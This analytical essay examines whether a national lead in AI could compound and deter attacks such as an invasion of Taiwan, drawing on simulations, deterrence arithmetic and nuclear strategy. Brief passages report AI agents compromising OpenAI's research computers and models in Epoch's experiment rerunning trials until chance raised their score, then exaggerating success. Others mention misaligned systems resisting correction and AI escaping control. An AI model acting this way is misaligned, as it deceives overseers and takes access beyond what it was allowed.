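Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) had self-reinforcing technology (a > 0). In another 80, the gap came from the loop through income and hardware, and in the remaining two it came from the loop between technology and deployment. The runs with self-reinforcing technology took about ten years on average to reach a 100-fold gap, and the others usually took longer.

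These shares depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so the headline figure of 79 per cent is not an estimate of how likely dominance is. Values of *a* range from −0.30 to 0.50, so five-eighths of the range is positive, and in this model the gap always widens when *a* is positive. It therefore had to widen in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. In the remaining 1,500 or so, the gap closed a little more than half the time, and only 82 runs, about 5 per cent, reached a 100-fold gap. The runs are more useful for showing that extreme dominance is common in the model if better AI speeds up its own improvement and rare if it doesn't.

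Sytsma also tested whether the follower could stop the leader once the leader was five times richer. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and new infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of allied and third-country markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20, and the average delay when it failed.

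| Policy | Strength | Prevented, ordinary technology | Delay | Prevented, self-reinforcing technology | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Weak | 30.1% | 2.6 years | 3.0% | 0.4 years |
| Denial | Medium | 67.5% | 4.9 years | 6.2% | 0.9 years |
| Denial | Strong | 92.8% | 6.9 years | 11.5% | 1.3 years |
| Containment | Weak | 9.6% | 0.4 years | 0.3% | 0.0 years |
| Containment | Medium | 14.5% | 0.8 years | 0.6% | 0.0 years |
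| Containment | Strong | 19.3% | 1.3 years | 0.8% | 0.1 years |

Acting earlier helps against self-reinforcing technology. Strong denial prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps in those runs when the follower began while the income gap was still small, compared with 11.5 per cent when it waited until the gap was five-fold. Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than force. This fits the self-reinforcing runs better than the runs with ordinary technology, where strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points and the strength of denial made a large difference. The figures for ordinary technology come from only about 80 runs.

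American export controls reverse the setup of this experiment, because the leader is restricting the follower. The results would apply more directly if democracies had fallen behind China, or if China cut off rare earths to slow the United States.

### What the model leaves out

Sytsma assumes that AI can perfectly replace human workers in every job, and that one unit of AI labour does between one and 16 times as much work as a person. The top figure is for an AI that works around the clock, about four times a human working week, and is four times as efficient. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes the assumption of perfect replacement and finds that dominance is still possible. But while people still do much of the work, extra AI adds less to income, so the gap takes longer to open.

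The model also has a single product, no trade in goods between the blocs, and fixed catch-up rates. In reality, a follower that is far behind has more to copy and more reason to try. Sytsma notes that if catching up grew stronger as the gap widened, some gaps that grow forever in the model would instead level off at a large size. The model leaves out alliances and other political responses, and Sytsma doesn't claim that a much richer bloc could dominate its rival militarily.

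The most important assumption for safety is that AI systems always do what their operators want. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had compromised its research computers. It then paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said he hopes the whole industry slows down (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026). A leader that doesn't slow down keeps more of its lead but could lose control of the systems that gave it the lead.

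### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Whether *a* is positive depends on how much AI helps to build better AI. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, and its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research "intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

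The agents are also improving quickly. In October they completed, without human help, 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs models for users.

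METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence of how much faster the models themselves are improving, which hours worked and tasks finished don't measure. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to internal information. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

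AI progress could accelerate sharply if each gain in speed brings the next one sooner. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human experts, within a year. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in METR's assessment. Outsiders can't properly check METR's finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing information that could speed up other developers.

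Tests of whether AI can do research by itself have gone much worse. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two leading models to invent a new training method. Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 hours of processor time and compared the results with a recent human invention that neither had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and then exaggerated their success. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training still fell short of it.

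In another study, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They finished the engineering without help, but the original researchers gave the resulting papers scores of two and one out of six, as MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports. The agents misjudged what would be worth publishing and kept pursuing approaches that weren't working. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests for AI. Its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

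Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do in real work. An extrapolation from METR's tests suggested that by September the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks four times out of five. Naam calculates that OpenAI's internal data imply a figure of only about 12 minutes, which makes the extrapolated figure 133 times as high. Some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses, but the gap is too large to ignore.

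Both sets of findings can be true, because an assistant that can't run a project can still greatly speed up the people who do. But the speed-up is limited as long as some of the work needs people. If AI did 80 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go five times as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and high-level planning is still a tiny part of what its agents do.

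A faster leader also doesn't necessarily have a growing lead, because only part of its extra speed adds to the gap. Software progress has been doubling what developers can get from the same compute about every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year. For the highest value of a, Sytsma supposes that automated research quadruples this rate, that half of the progress counts towards the technology gap, and that a quarter of the extra speed never reaches the follower. Quadrupling the rate adds three times the original, so a is 1.4 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.5. With METR's two-fold speed-up, the same formula gives about 0.18, which is still enough to widen the gap.

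But the formula applies only if the leader alone has automated research, and Sytsma gives no evidence for the quarter that stays out of the follower's reach. Chinese developers can use AI agents too. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October the best open-weight model was only six or seven months behind the top closed ones in cybersecurity. If research agents spread as quickly, a Chinese laboratory could get a similar speed-up about half a year after its American rivals, or sooner if distillation helped.

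The lead in months might then stay the same while the difference in ability grew. At twice the old pace, a seven-month lag represents as much progress as a 14-month lag did before. The 2026 evidence supports this version of compounding best. For the lead in months to grow as well, American laboratories would have to keep their best research systems private and prevent theft and copying for years.

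### Chips, power and factories

Human and AI researchers both need chips to test their ideas. OpenAI says compute may limit progress more as other bottlenecks ease. A chip shortage slows both sides, but it slows China more because China has fewer chips. This is the strongest part of Anthropic's case that a lead can compound.

But hardware can't multiply as quickly as software. Sytsma cites estimates that a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5 years. Sytsma uses these to derive a range of rates at which a hardware gap would shrink if the leader spent none of its extra income on new capacity. The United States has about 5.3 times as much high-end AI compute as China, according to the US Federal Reserve. After ten years, that ratio would fall to about 1.8 to one at Sytsma's slowest rate, and the gap would almost disappear at the fastest.

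This calculation is probably too pessimistic for the United States, because China can't buy the most advanced lithography machines and American companies will keep investing. But China could solve problems in ten years that it can't solve in two, and even Amodei thinks it will probably catch up in chips within 15 years.

The leader also has to turn its income into working data centres. Sytsma considers new spending on AI hardware of between 0.3 per cent of national output a year, which is close to recent levels, and 10 per cent, which would be a wartime level of spending. Even spending 10 per cent couldn't end the American power shortage immediately.

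Sytsma's simulations give one bloc a head start in technology, deployment and hardware alike, but in 2026 the leads are split. American laboratories have better models and more chips, while China has more robots and electricity, and Kahl and Mitre describe Chinese "dark factories" that run day and night without human workers. If most of the income from AI comes from manufacturing, China could trail in models and still have the money to invest in chips. A decisive advantage would then be harder for either side to reach than the simulations suggest. The United States would be much more likely to reach one if AI became able to do all AI research within a few years, while China was still short of chips.

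## How could a lead in AI deter an attack?

Even a large and lasting lead in AI won't deter an attack unless it changes what a rival's leaders expect to happen if they attack. In the simplest version of their choice, they attack if

pV − C > S

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, V is what success would be worth to them, C is the expected harm to them from attacking (losses, sanctions and retaliation), and S is the value of not attacking.

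Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is 100, p is 0.5, C is 35 and S is 10. The attack is worth 0.5 × 100 − 35 = 15, which is more than S, so the rival attacks. If a lead in AI helps the defender cut p to 0.3, the attack is worth −5 and the rival holds back. The rival attacks only if p is above (C + S) ÷ V, which is 0.45 here, so a small cut in p from 0.46 to 0.44 would prevent the attack but a much larger cut from 0.8 to 0.5 would not.

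| Invented situation (V = 100) | p | C | S | pV − C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lead | 0.5 | 35 | 10 | 15 | Attacks |
| Stronger defence | 0.3 | 35 | 10 | −5 | Holds back |
| Heavier penalties | 0.5 | 45 | 10 | 5 | Holds back |
| More to gain from peace | 0.5 | 35 | 20 | 15 | Holds back |
| Stronger defence, but a bleaker future for the rival | 0.4 | 35 | 0 | 5 | Attacks |

In the last row, the lead strengthens the defence but also convinces the rival that it will be much worse off if it waits, so the rival attacks anyway.

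The rival's leaders act on their own estimates of these numbers, as Karl Mueller of RAND points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Mueller sorts the ways of preventing an attack into three strategies, which match the three terms that a defender can change. Protection lowers p, threats raise C, and reassurance and rewards raise S. He is writing about attacks on AI laboratories and data centres, but he says many of his points apply to other attacks.

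Mueller also warns that lowering p has little effect when attacking takes few resources. Suppose a hacking campaign has a 2 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100, uses resources worth 1, and the hackers gain nothing by stopping. The campaign's expected value is 0.02 × 100 − 1 = 1, so they carry on.

### What a better model has to lead to

CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a September 2026 report by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, describes the steps a country must take to win with superior AI. It has to develop the AI, deploy it, gain a specific competitive advantage from it, and turn that advantage into victory despite its adversary's responses. The advantage could be decisive, substantial, negligible or even counterproductive. Lohn expects few decisive advantages because of bottlenecks unrelated to AI, adversaries' countermeasures, and a lead that may itself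 be too "small and fleeting". An American lead of four to nine months in models fits that description.

Lohn argues that a government also needs a theory of victory, an account of how its advantage will produce the result it wants. Lohn describes six, including cooperation, dominance and denial. Cooperation spreads the supply chain and the rewards among partners. Dominance means the stronger side can impose its will and the weaker side can do little about it, and Lohn says this has been the main American approach to AI. Denial stops adversaries from achieving their goals, for example through export controls. Deterring an invasion of Taiwan requires only denial. Taiwan and its friends have to be able to stop a landing, which is a much smaller task than dominating China.

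CNAS lists five mechanisms by which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- downstream political effects.

New weapons affect p most directly, and growth helps pay for them. But losing control of the AI would hurt the country that built it, and the political effects could also hurt that country if mass unemployment made its voters unwilling to support a distant ally. CNAS adds that AGI has to perform specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and that converting AGI into power could sometimes prove unworkable.

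### Stopping an invasion

A better AI model can make an invasion of Taiwan less likely to succeed only if engineers use it to improve sensors, drones or targeting software, factories make the equipment, and soldiers train with it. To be deterred, Chinese leaders also have to notice the improvement.

The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND collection, guesses that AGI would favour defence if both sides had it. Attackers expose themselves when they cross ground, and better targeting makes that more dangerous. An army bound for Taiwan would be exposed throughout the sea crossing. But Fearon also warns that if China improved its targeting first, it could disable American forces early in an attack, and Chinese missiles already threaten American bases in the western Pacific.

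*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND study by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), examines how AI could change the balance in war between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber offence and cyber defence.

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes a hypothetical battle between 300 autonomous jets, able to destroy nine enemy aircraft for every jet lost, and 950 cheaper drones. Under the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition from the First World War, a force's strength is the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number. The jets score 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones score 950² = 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left. Numbers matter so much because a larger force fires more shots and spreads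 the enemy's fire over more targets.

The 950 drones may also cost less in total than the 300 superb jets. The researchers estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. If the superb jets cost as much as J-20s, the drones would cost about a third less in total.

A lead in AI models may give American drones better software and double the quality of each one. But under the square law, China could cancel that out with about 41 per cent more drones, and it has the factories and batteries to make them. The law assumes that every aircraft can find and fire at every enemy, which real battles rarely allow, but it shows how large a lead in quality must be to make up for producing fewer drones.

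AI can help find enemy forces by combining satellite images, radar and intercepted signals faster than any analyst. It can also help forces hide by directing decoys, generating fake radio traffic and timing troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage. The researchers think the fog of war will persist and may thicken, partly because extra computing power can't reliably solve the problem of combining data from many sensors in time. Taiwan would probably gain more from this than China, because it can hide mobile missile launchers among its hills and towns, while an invasion fleet has to cross open water. China could still use decoys to conceal where it planned to land.

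The researchers expect armies to keep today's mixed command system, in which senior officers set the goals and local units decide how to reach them. AI makes both levels more capable, but each still knows things the other doesn't. AI can also cut the time a military staff needs for a decision from days to minutes, according to CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*. China's strategy, however, is to disrupt American decision networks with cyberattacks, electronic warfare and long-range strikes, and faster decisions help little if headquarters can't send them to its units.

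Production and adoption are the steps most likely to fail. Fearon points out that even a brilliant AI design for a drone swarm needs factories, production processes and thousands of decisions by people who want different things. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared armed forces that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. His comparison appears in *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based on interviews with national security leaders. OpenAI would profit from faster adoption, but Danzig's remark is evidence against the military value of the company's lead.

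Rushing to adopt military AI also risks deploying misaligned systems. An imperfect logistics system wastes some supplies, but a misaligned one may consistently pursue the wrong goal and resist correction (CNAS, 2026). Its mistakes would then add up, whereas an ordinary system's might cancel out.

### Making hacking harder

AI reduces p for a cyberattack if a model finds a flaw before the attackers do, the software's maker writes a fix, and everyone who runs the software installs it. Mythos Preview helped Firefox's makers find and fix flaws quickly. Installation is the step most likely to fail, because while a browser can update itself overnight, a water company may be running old control software that it can't easily take offline.

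The RAND researchers are fairly hopeful about cyber defence. Defenders now have to protect millions of lines of code, while attackers need to find only one flaw. If AI helps programmers write software with far fewer flaws, defenders gain more than attackers. But AI systems are also new targets, and an attacker who took over an AI security monitor could gain access to the whole network. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviews the wider debate without trying to settle which side will benefit.

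A lead in models also doesn't protect anyone by itself. In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) argues that a Chinese system able to run a cyber campaign without human help would threaten the United States even if an American system were better. Remler wants governments to measure what Chinese models can do as well as how far they trail. This is a strong objection to treating the gap in months as a measure of safety, because p depends on how a Chinese model compares with the defences of a particular hospital or power grid. The American lead helps only if those defences already use the better American models.

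Cyber skills may do more to deter an invasion than to deter hacking. Fearon notes that commanders who suspect an enemy is inside their systems lose confidence in any complex operation, because they can't tell whether a failure is their own fault or sabotage. A landing on Taiwan would require thousands of ships, aircraft and supply runs to work together, whereas a small hacking operation can fail repeatedly without doing its organisers much harm. Fearon expects this loss of confidence to favour peace slightly when both sides have similar skills. If only one side could find and remove intruders and disable its enemy's networks, its own attacks would become much more dangerous.

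### Faster weapons research and production

Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI has made research on undersea sensors ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have advanced as much as it otherwise would in a century, and the newest American missile submarines would face detection methods that their designers had not expected until long after the submarines retired. A lead like this could lower p by producing better defences, or raise C by producing better weapons for retaliation.

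But before a model's idea can change a rival's calculation about whether to attack, scientists have to test the idea, engineers have to build a prototype, a government has to buy the system, a factory has to produce it and a navy has to learn to use it. Pruet and colleagues concede that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics. The evidence comes partly from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales, and 31 to 51 per cent on the direct costs of what they sell.

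These figures support a large saving but not, by themselves, a tenfold one. If AI reduced the cost of research, administration and sales to nothing, the companies would still have to pay their direct costs, which are 31 to 51 per cent of the total. Those would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent to bring the total down to a tenth of today's. Pimpale responds that components are expensive mainly because of research and testing. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. This is a good reason to expect cheaper satellites, but it's less convincing for products like explosives and ship hulls, where materials and physical work account for more of the cost. This route is therefore most likely to fail at testing or production.

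### Penalties, allies and rewards

A lead in AI can help deter an attack if rivals come to depend on the leader's models and chips. The leader and its allies have to agree to cut off a rival that attacks, and the rival has to believe that they would do so and that it couldn't find a replacement. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher and another contributor to the RAND collection, lists tariffs, limits on financial transactions, visa bans and full trade embargoes as possible penalties for states that break AI safety standards. Governments could threaten the same measures against an invader.

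A coalition can't threaten to cut off what it already withholds from China, which includes most advanced chips. To make chips a useful threat, Washington would first have to sell China enough of them that losing them would hurt, which would narrow the lead. The coalition also depends on China, which could answer an embargo by cutting off magnets and rare earths. Agreement among the allies is the step most likely to fail, because each would lose trade and some would lose much more than others.

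An alliance can also change p. Suppose that an attack has a 60 per cent chance of success if Taiwan's friends stay out and a 20 per cent chance if they fight. If Beijing thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that they will fight, p is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6, or 0.5. If it thinks there is a 75 per cent chance, p falls to 0.3. These are the two values from the opening example, so changing Beijing's view of whether Taiwan's friends will fight can lower p as much as a large technical improvement.

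AI could help to make allies more willing to fight if the leader shared its best cyber defences, intelligence and drones, which would leave them better armed and better protected. The leader has to be willing to share these, its allies have to connect them to their own forces, and the allies' governments have to decide to fight. The last condition is the most doubtful. Even if a better model protected Japan's ports, a Japanese prime minister might still refuse to risk them for Taiwan.

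Rewards deter an attack by raising S. AI might produce new medicines, cheaper energy or faster growth, and the leader could offer a share of these benefits to a rival that kept the peace. Brundage suggests offering early access to the commercial benefits of AI and preferential access to some knowledge about its abilities. In the opening example, raising S from 10 to 20 would prevent the attack without any improvement in defence.

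This route is most likely to fail because the rival doubts that the benefits will continue. An elected government can promise technology today and lose office to an opponent who cancels the deal. The leading country may also fear that whatever it shares will make its rival stronger. And if the offer came as part of the entente strategy, Chinese leaders might see it as another threat.

### Showing a capability without losing it

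A capability can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. Satellite images can show how many warships a country has, but not how good its AI models are. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI may not be sudden or observable, and Pruet and colleagues think discoveries inside a small data centre could be almost impossible to see from outside.

But revealing a capability may destroy it. If American officials proved that they could switch off Chinese radars through a software flaw, Chinese engineers would search for the flaw and fix it. Taiwan could reveal that it had thousands of drones hidden near its beaches without making them useless, though they would be easier to attack if Beijing knew where they were. Defences like these are therefore easier to use for deterrence than secret cyberweapons.

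CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* gives three reasons a state might reveal a secret capability during a crisis: to substitute for military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, and to compensate for weakness on the battlefield. Governments can also show a general skill without revealing a plan. The British and American test of Kimi K3 showed how well leading American models can hack, but did not reveal which Chinese systems an American agency might target.

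Pruet and colleagues propose two measures that could help in a similar way. National inference compute is the amount of useful AI output a country can sustain. Compute mobilisation latency is how long a country's chips take to be ready after its government decides to use them for a national purpose. A country could have enormous computing power spread among private companies and still be slow to use it in a crisis.

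The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which neither side knows what the other has, so a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Brundage answers that speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. His objection is to the speed, so a slower race with more public testing could be compatible with both views.

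A threat also has to be credible. If the rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing 100, the threat adds 10 to C, which is enough to deter the attack in the opening example. If it thinks the chance is only 3 per cent, the threat adds 3 and the rival attacks. Mueller observes that nuclear threats can work even when they are doubtful, because a small chance of catastrophe is still frightening. Threats of smaller punishments need to be more credible. A public red line makes a threat more credible, but it also shows an opponent how far it can safely go. Threatening punishment does little to deter attackers who expect to remain anonymous, as hackers often do.

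The leading country may also be unwilling to use its advantage. After OpenAI's agents compromised the company's own research computers, a president might reasonably hesitate to give similar systems control of weapons. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders may doubt whether Washington could effectively control AGI built by a private American laboratory. Automating retaliation, as in the doomsday machine imagined by the strategist Herman Kahn, would remove doubt about a leader's willingness to retaliate, but a false alarm could then start a war.

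### Can AI offset nuclear weapons?

China and Russia both have a second-strike capability, meaning they could destroy American cities even after suffering a nuclear attack. Fearon says that this capability turns conflicts between great powers from wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, into auctions, in which the two sides bid by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is weaker. North Korea has a tiny economy and far fewer warheads than the United States, but its weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous, and Kim Jong Un has kept building them despite American superiority.

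In a war over Taiwan, China's nuclear weapons wouldn't stop a drone from sinking a landing ship, so deterrence by denial could still work. But those weapons would make it dangerous for Washington to threaten the mainland with severe punishment, especially if Beijing cared more about the island than Washington did. They also limit how far the United States could use AI to coerce China.

AI could remove this limit only by letting the leader destroy a rival's weapons before launch, stop the launch orders from getting through, or shoot down the missiles. Pimpale argues that a large enough lead could make this possible. The attacker would have to do six things:

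- prevent the rival from launching as soon as its sensors detected an attack
- find and destroy its submarines
- find and destroy its mobile launchers
- destroy its silos
- intercept any missiles that survived
- overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

Pimpale thinks cost, not physics, has been the main obstacle to all this. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, an attacker can't afford to defend itself against the rival's missiles that it fails to destroy. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, interceptors would be cheaper than the missiles they stop. The leader could then launch tens of thousands of them into orbit. It could also pay for satellites that look for submarines' wakes with radar or search the upper 200 metres of the sea with lasers, and for underwater drones to follow any submarines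 they find. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which Pimpale estimates might reduce the deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the taboo.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued the opposite on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They grant that AI will help with parts of the problem, especially finding mobile launchers in huge image collections. But seawater blocks most of the signals that reveal ships and aircraft, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. A submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one submarine would be a disaster for the attacker.

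The defender also has cheap countermeasures. It can put netting over roads, build decoy launchers, drive the real ones faster and play recordings of submarine noise underwater. Winter-Levy says that the United States is discussing a missile defence system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Cutting off a rival's leaders wouldn't guarantee safety either. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry sealed letters that may order retaliation if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

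Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon mentions smuggling small devices into a country in advance and releasing underwater drones near its ports. Fearon also argues that some of the defender's choices are impossible to predict. If a general chooses a route by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligent system can't know the result before the order goes out.

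The best argument against a disarming strike is that nobody could test it. Suppose an attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 nuclear launchers. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 per cent. Even with a 99.9 per cent chance for each launcher, the chance of destroying all 100 is only about 90 per cent, and the attacker would have to trust that figure without having rehearsed the operation against the real targets. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon.

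The two sides disagree most about speed. Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff, in which AI improved too suddenly for rivals to respond, could change the conclusion. But Pimpale's plan requires enormous numbers of satellites, interceptors and drones. China could watch the United States build them and would have years to add launchers and decoys. Since a net costs much less than a satellite, cheaper engineering wouldn't necessarily favor the leader. Within ten years, AI is therefore more likely to raise the cost of protecting second-strike forces than to make them useless.

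Nuclear deterrence could still become less stable during those years. Pimpale expects states that fear for their deterrent to enlarge their arsenals, shorten their decision times and rely more on launching at the first warning, even if nobody completes the satellites and interceptors. China might respond this way even to an American lead too small to disarm it.

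## Could a lead provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent?

A lead in AI can make an attack less attractive to a rival and still provoke one, if it makes waiting look even worse. Suppose a stronger defence has cut the value of an attack to −5, as in the earlier example, but the rival's leaders value waiting at −20 because they expect the other side to be able to dictate to them within ten years. Attacking still has a negative value, but it is 15 points better than waiting.

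Strategists call an attack preventive when the attacker strikes now because it expects to be weaker later. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so a government can be tempted to attack preventively and still decide against it.

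Taiwan makes the problem worse because the American lead depends on its chips, which gives Beijing an extra reason to attack the island. Defences against a landing wouldn't remove that reason, since China could wreck the chip factories without landing an army. China would lose chips and trade as well, but leaders who thought they were about to fall permanently behind might accept that. FP Analytics warned in a March 2025 report, cited by Bauschard, that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became durable. That warning is not evidence that Chinese leaders plan to do either.

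### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

The leading country could promise not to exploit its future advantage, but it would have to keep that promise after becoming strong enough to break it safely. No court could enforce it, and the president who made it might be out of office by then. James Fearon made this "commitment problem" a standard explanation of war in a 1995 article.

Suppose the rival values waiting at 10 if the leader keeps its promise to behave well and at −90 if the leader exploits its advantage. If the rival thinks the chance of exploitation is 30 per cent, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 90 = −20, as in the example above. An attack worth −5 becomes the better choice once the chance of exploitation passes 15 per cent. To prevent an attack, the leader therefore has to persuade a suspicious government that it is at least 85 per cent likely to behave well for years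 to come.

| Invented case | Waiting, if the leader behaves well | Waiting, if it doesn't | Rival attacks if it puts the chance of exploitation above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | −90 | 15% |
| Rival shares in the benefits of AI | 25 | −90 | 26% |
| Rival's nuclear forces stay safe | 10 | −30 | 37.5% |

In this example, limiting the harm a lead could do helps more than sharing its rewards. China has less to fear from American drones and chips if it is sure of its nuclear forces. American plans to hunt its submarines or intercept all its missiles would therefore make waiting look worse to China, even if the plans never worked. Inspections could also help by giving the rival some warning before the leader's behaviour changed.

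The leader's stated aims also matter, and they are easy to change. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, cite Amodei's hopes for "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991" as reasons for China and Russia to fear for their security. Chinese leaders who have studied the Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 are unlikely to take the second phrase to mean that they would be left alone.

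### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* assumes that rivals will act before a state reaches superintelligence. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who at the time ran Scale AI, a company that supplied data to AI developers and had contracts with the American military. They argue that a state close to superintelligence threatens everyone else whether or not it keeps control of the system. The largest AI projects are hard to hide and very expensive to protect, so other states can threaten to disable them, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to try for dominance.

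The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the great powers. To keep it stable, they want governments to agree on what counts as escalation, build large data centres far from cities, and use inspections to tell ordinary AI services from projects meant to achieve dominance. They also want formal understandings against fortifying data centres, much as the 1972 treaty on missile defence kept both superpowers vulnerable.

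They support export controls, American chip factories and military use of AI, but oppose a crash programme to monopolise superintelligence because they think China would not "sit idle". Their central prediction is that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". If they are right, a lead as large as Anthropic recommends could provoke the aggression it is meant to deter.

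One practical weakness of MAIM is that nobody knows where the red line is. AI improves gradually, without an unmistakable event like a nuclear launch. OpenAI's research agents doubled their success rate on one class of tasks between March and October 2026, but a Chinese general would have had no clear signal to act on any single day in those months. The same data centre can also serve customers during the day and train a more dangerous system at night. A frightened government might attack a harmless project, or wait until it was too late to stop a dangerous one.

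*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in a RAND newsletter, calls MAIM a compelling idea but objects to great powers enforcing limits on AI by threatening to attack each other. It recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. A defence of MAIM in AI Frontiers, an online magazine on AI policy, replies that the tension comes from building superintelligence and would exist without the doctrine. That is probably true, but a doctrine can still make things worse if it leads officials to see sabotage as routine enforcement when the other side would call it an act of war.

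### Is racing a trap?

Katzke and Futerman reach a different conclusion from similar assumptions. For the sake of argument, they agree with supporters of a race that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. They argue that these assumptions make racing self-defeating. A rival that expects to lose everything has good reason to attack first. A system able to defeat every army would be disastrous if it escaped control. And whoever commanded it could overpower a democracy's own courts and legislature, so the democracy might not survive even if it won the race.

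Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because the lead disappears if Chinese spies can steal the research, and China has more reason to use force if they can't. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war: its rivals don't understand what is at stake, it hides its progress, or the race is so close that China still expects to win. But a close race leaves no time for safety work, and having that time is often the reason people give for wanting a lead. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which states that had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict, although players in a game risk much less than a real government would.

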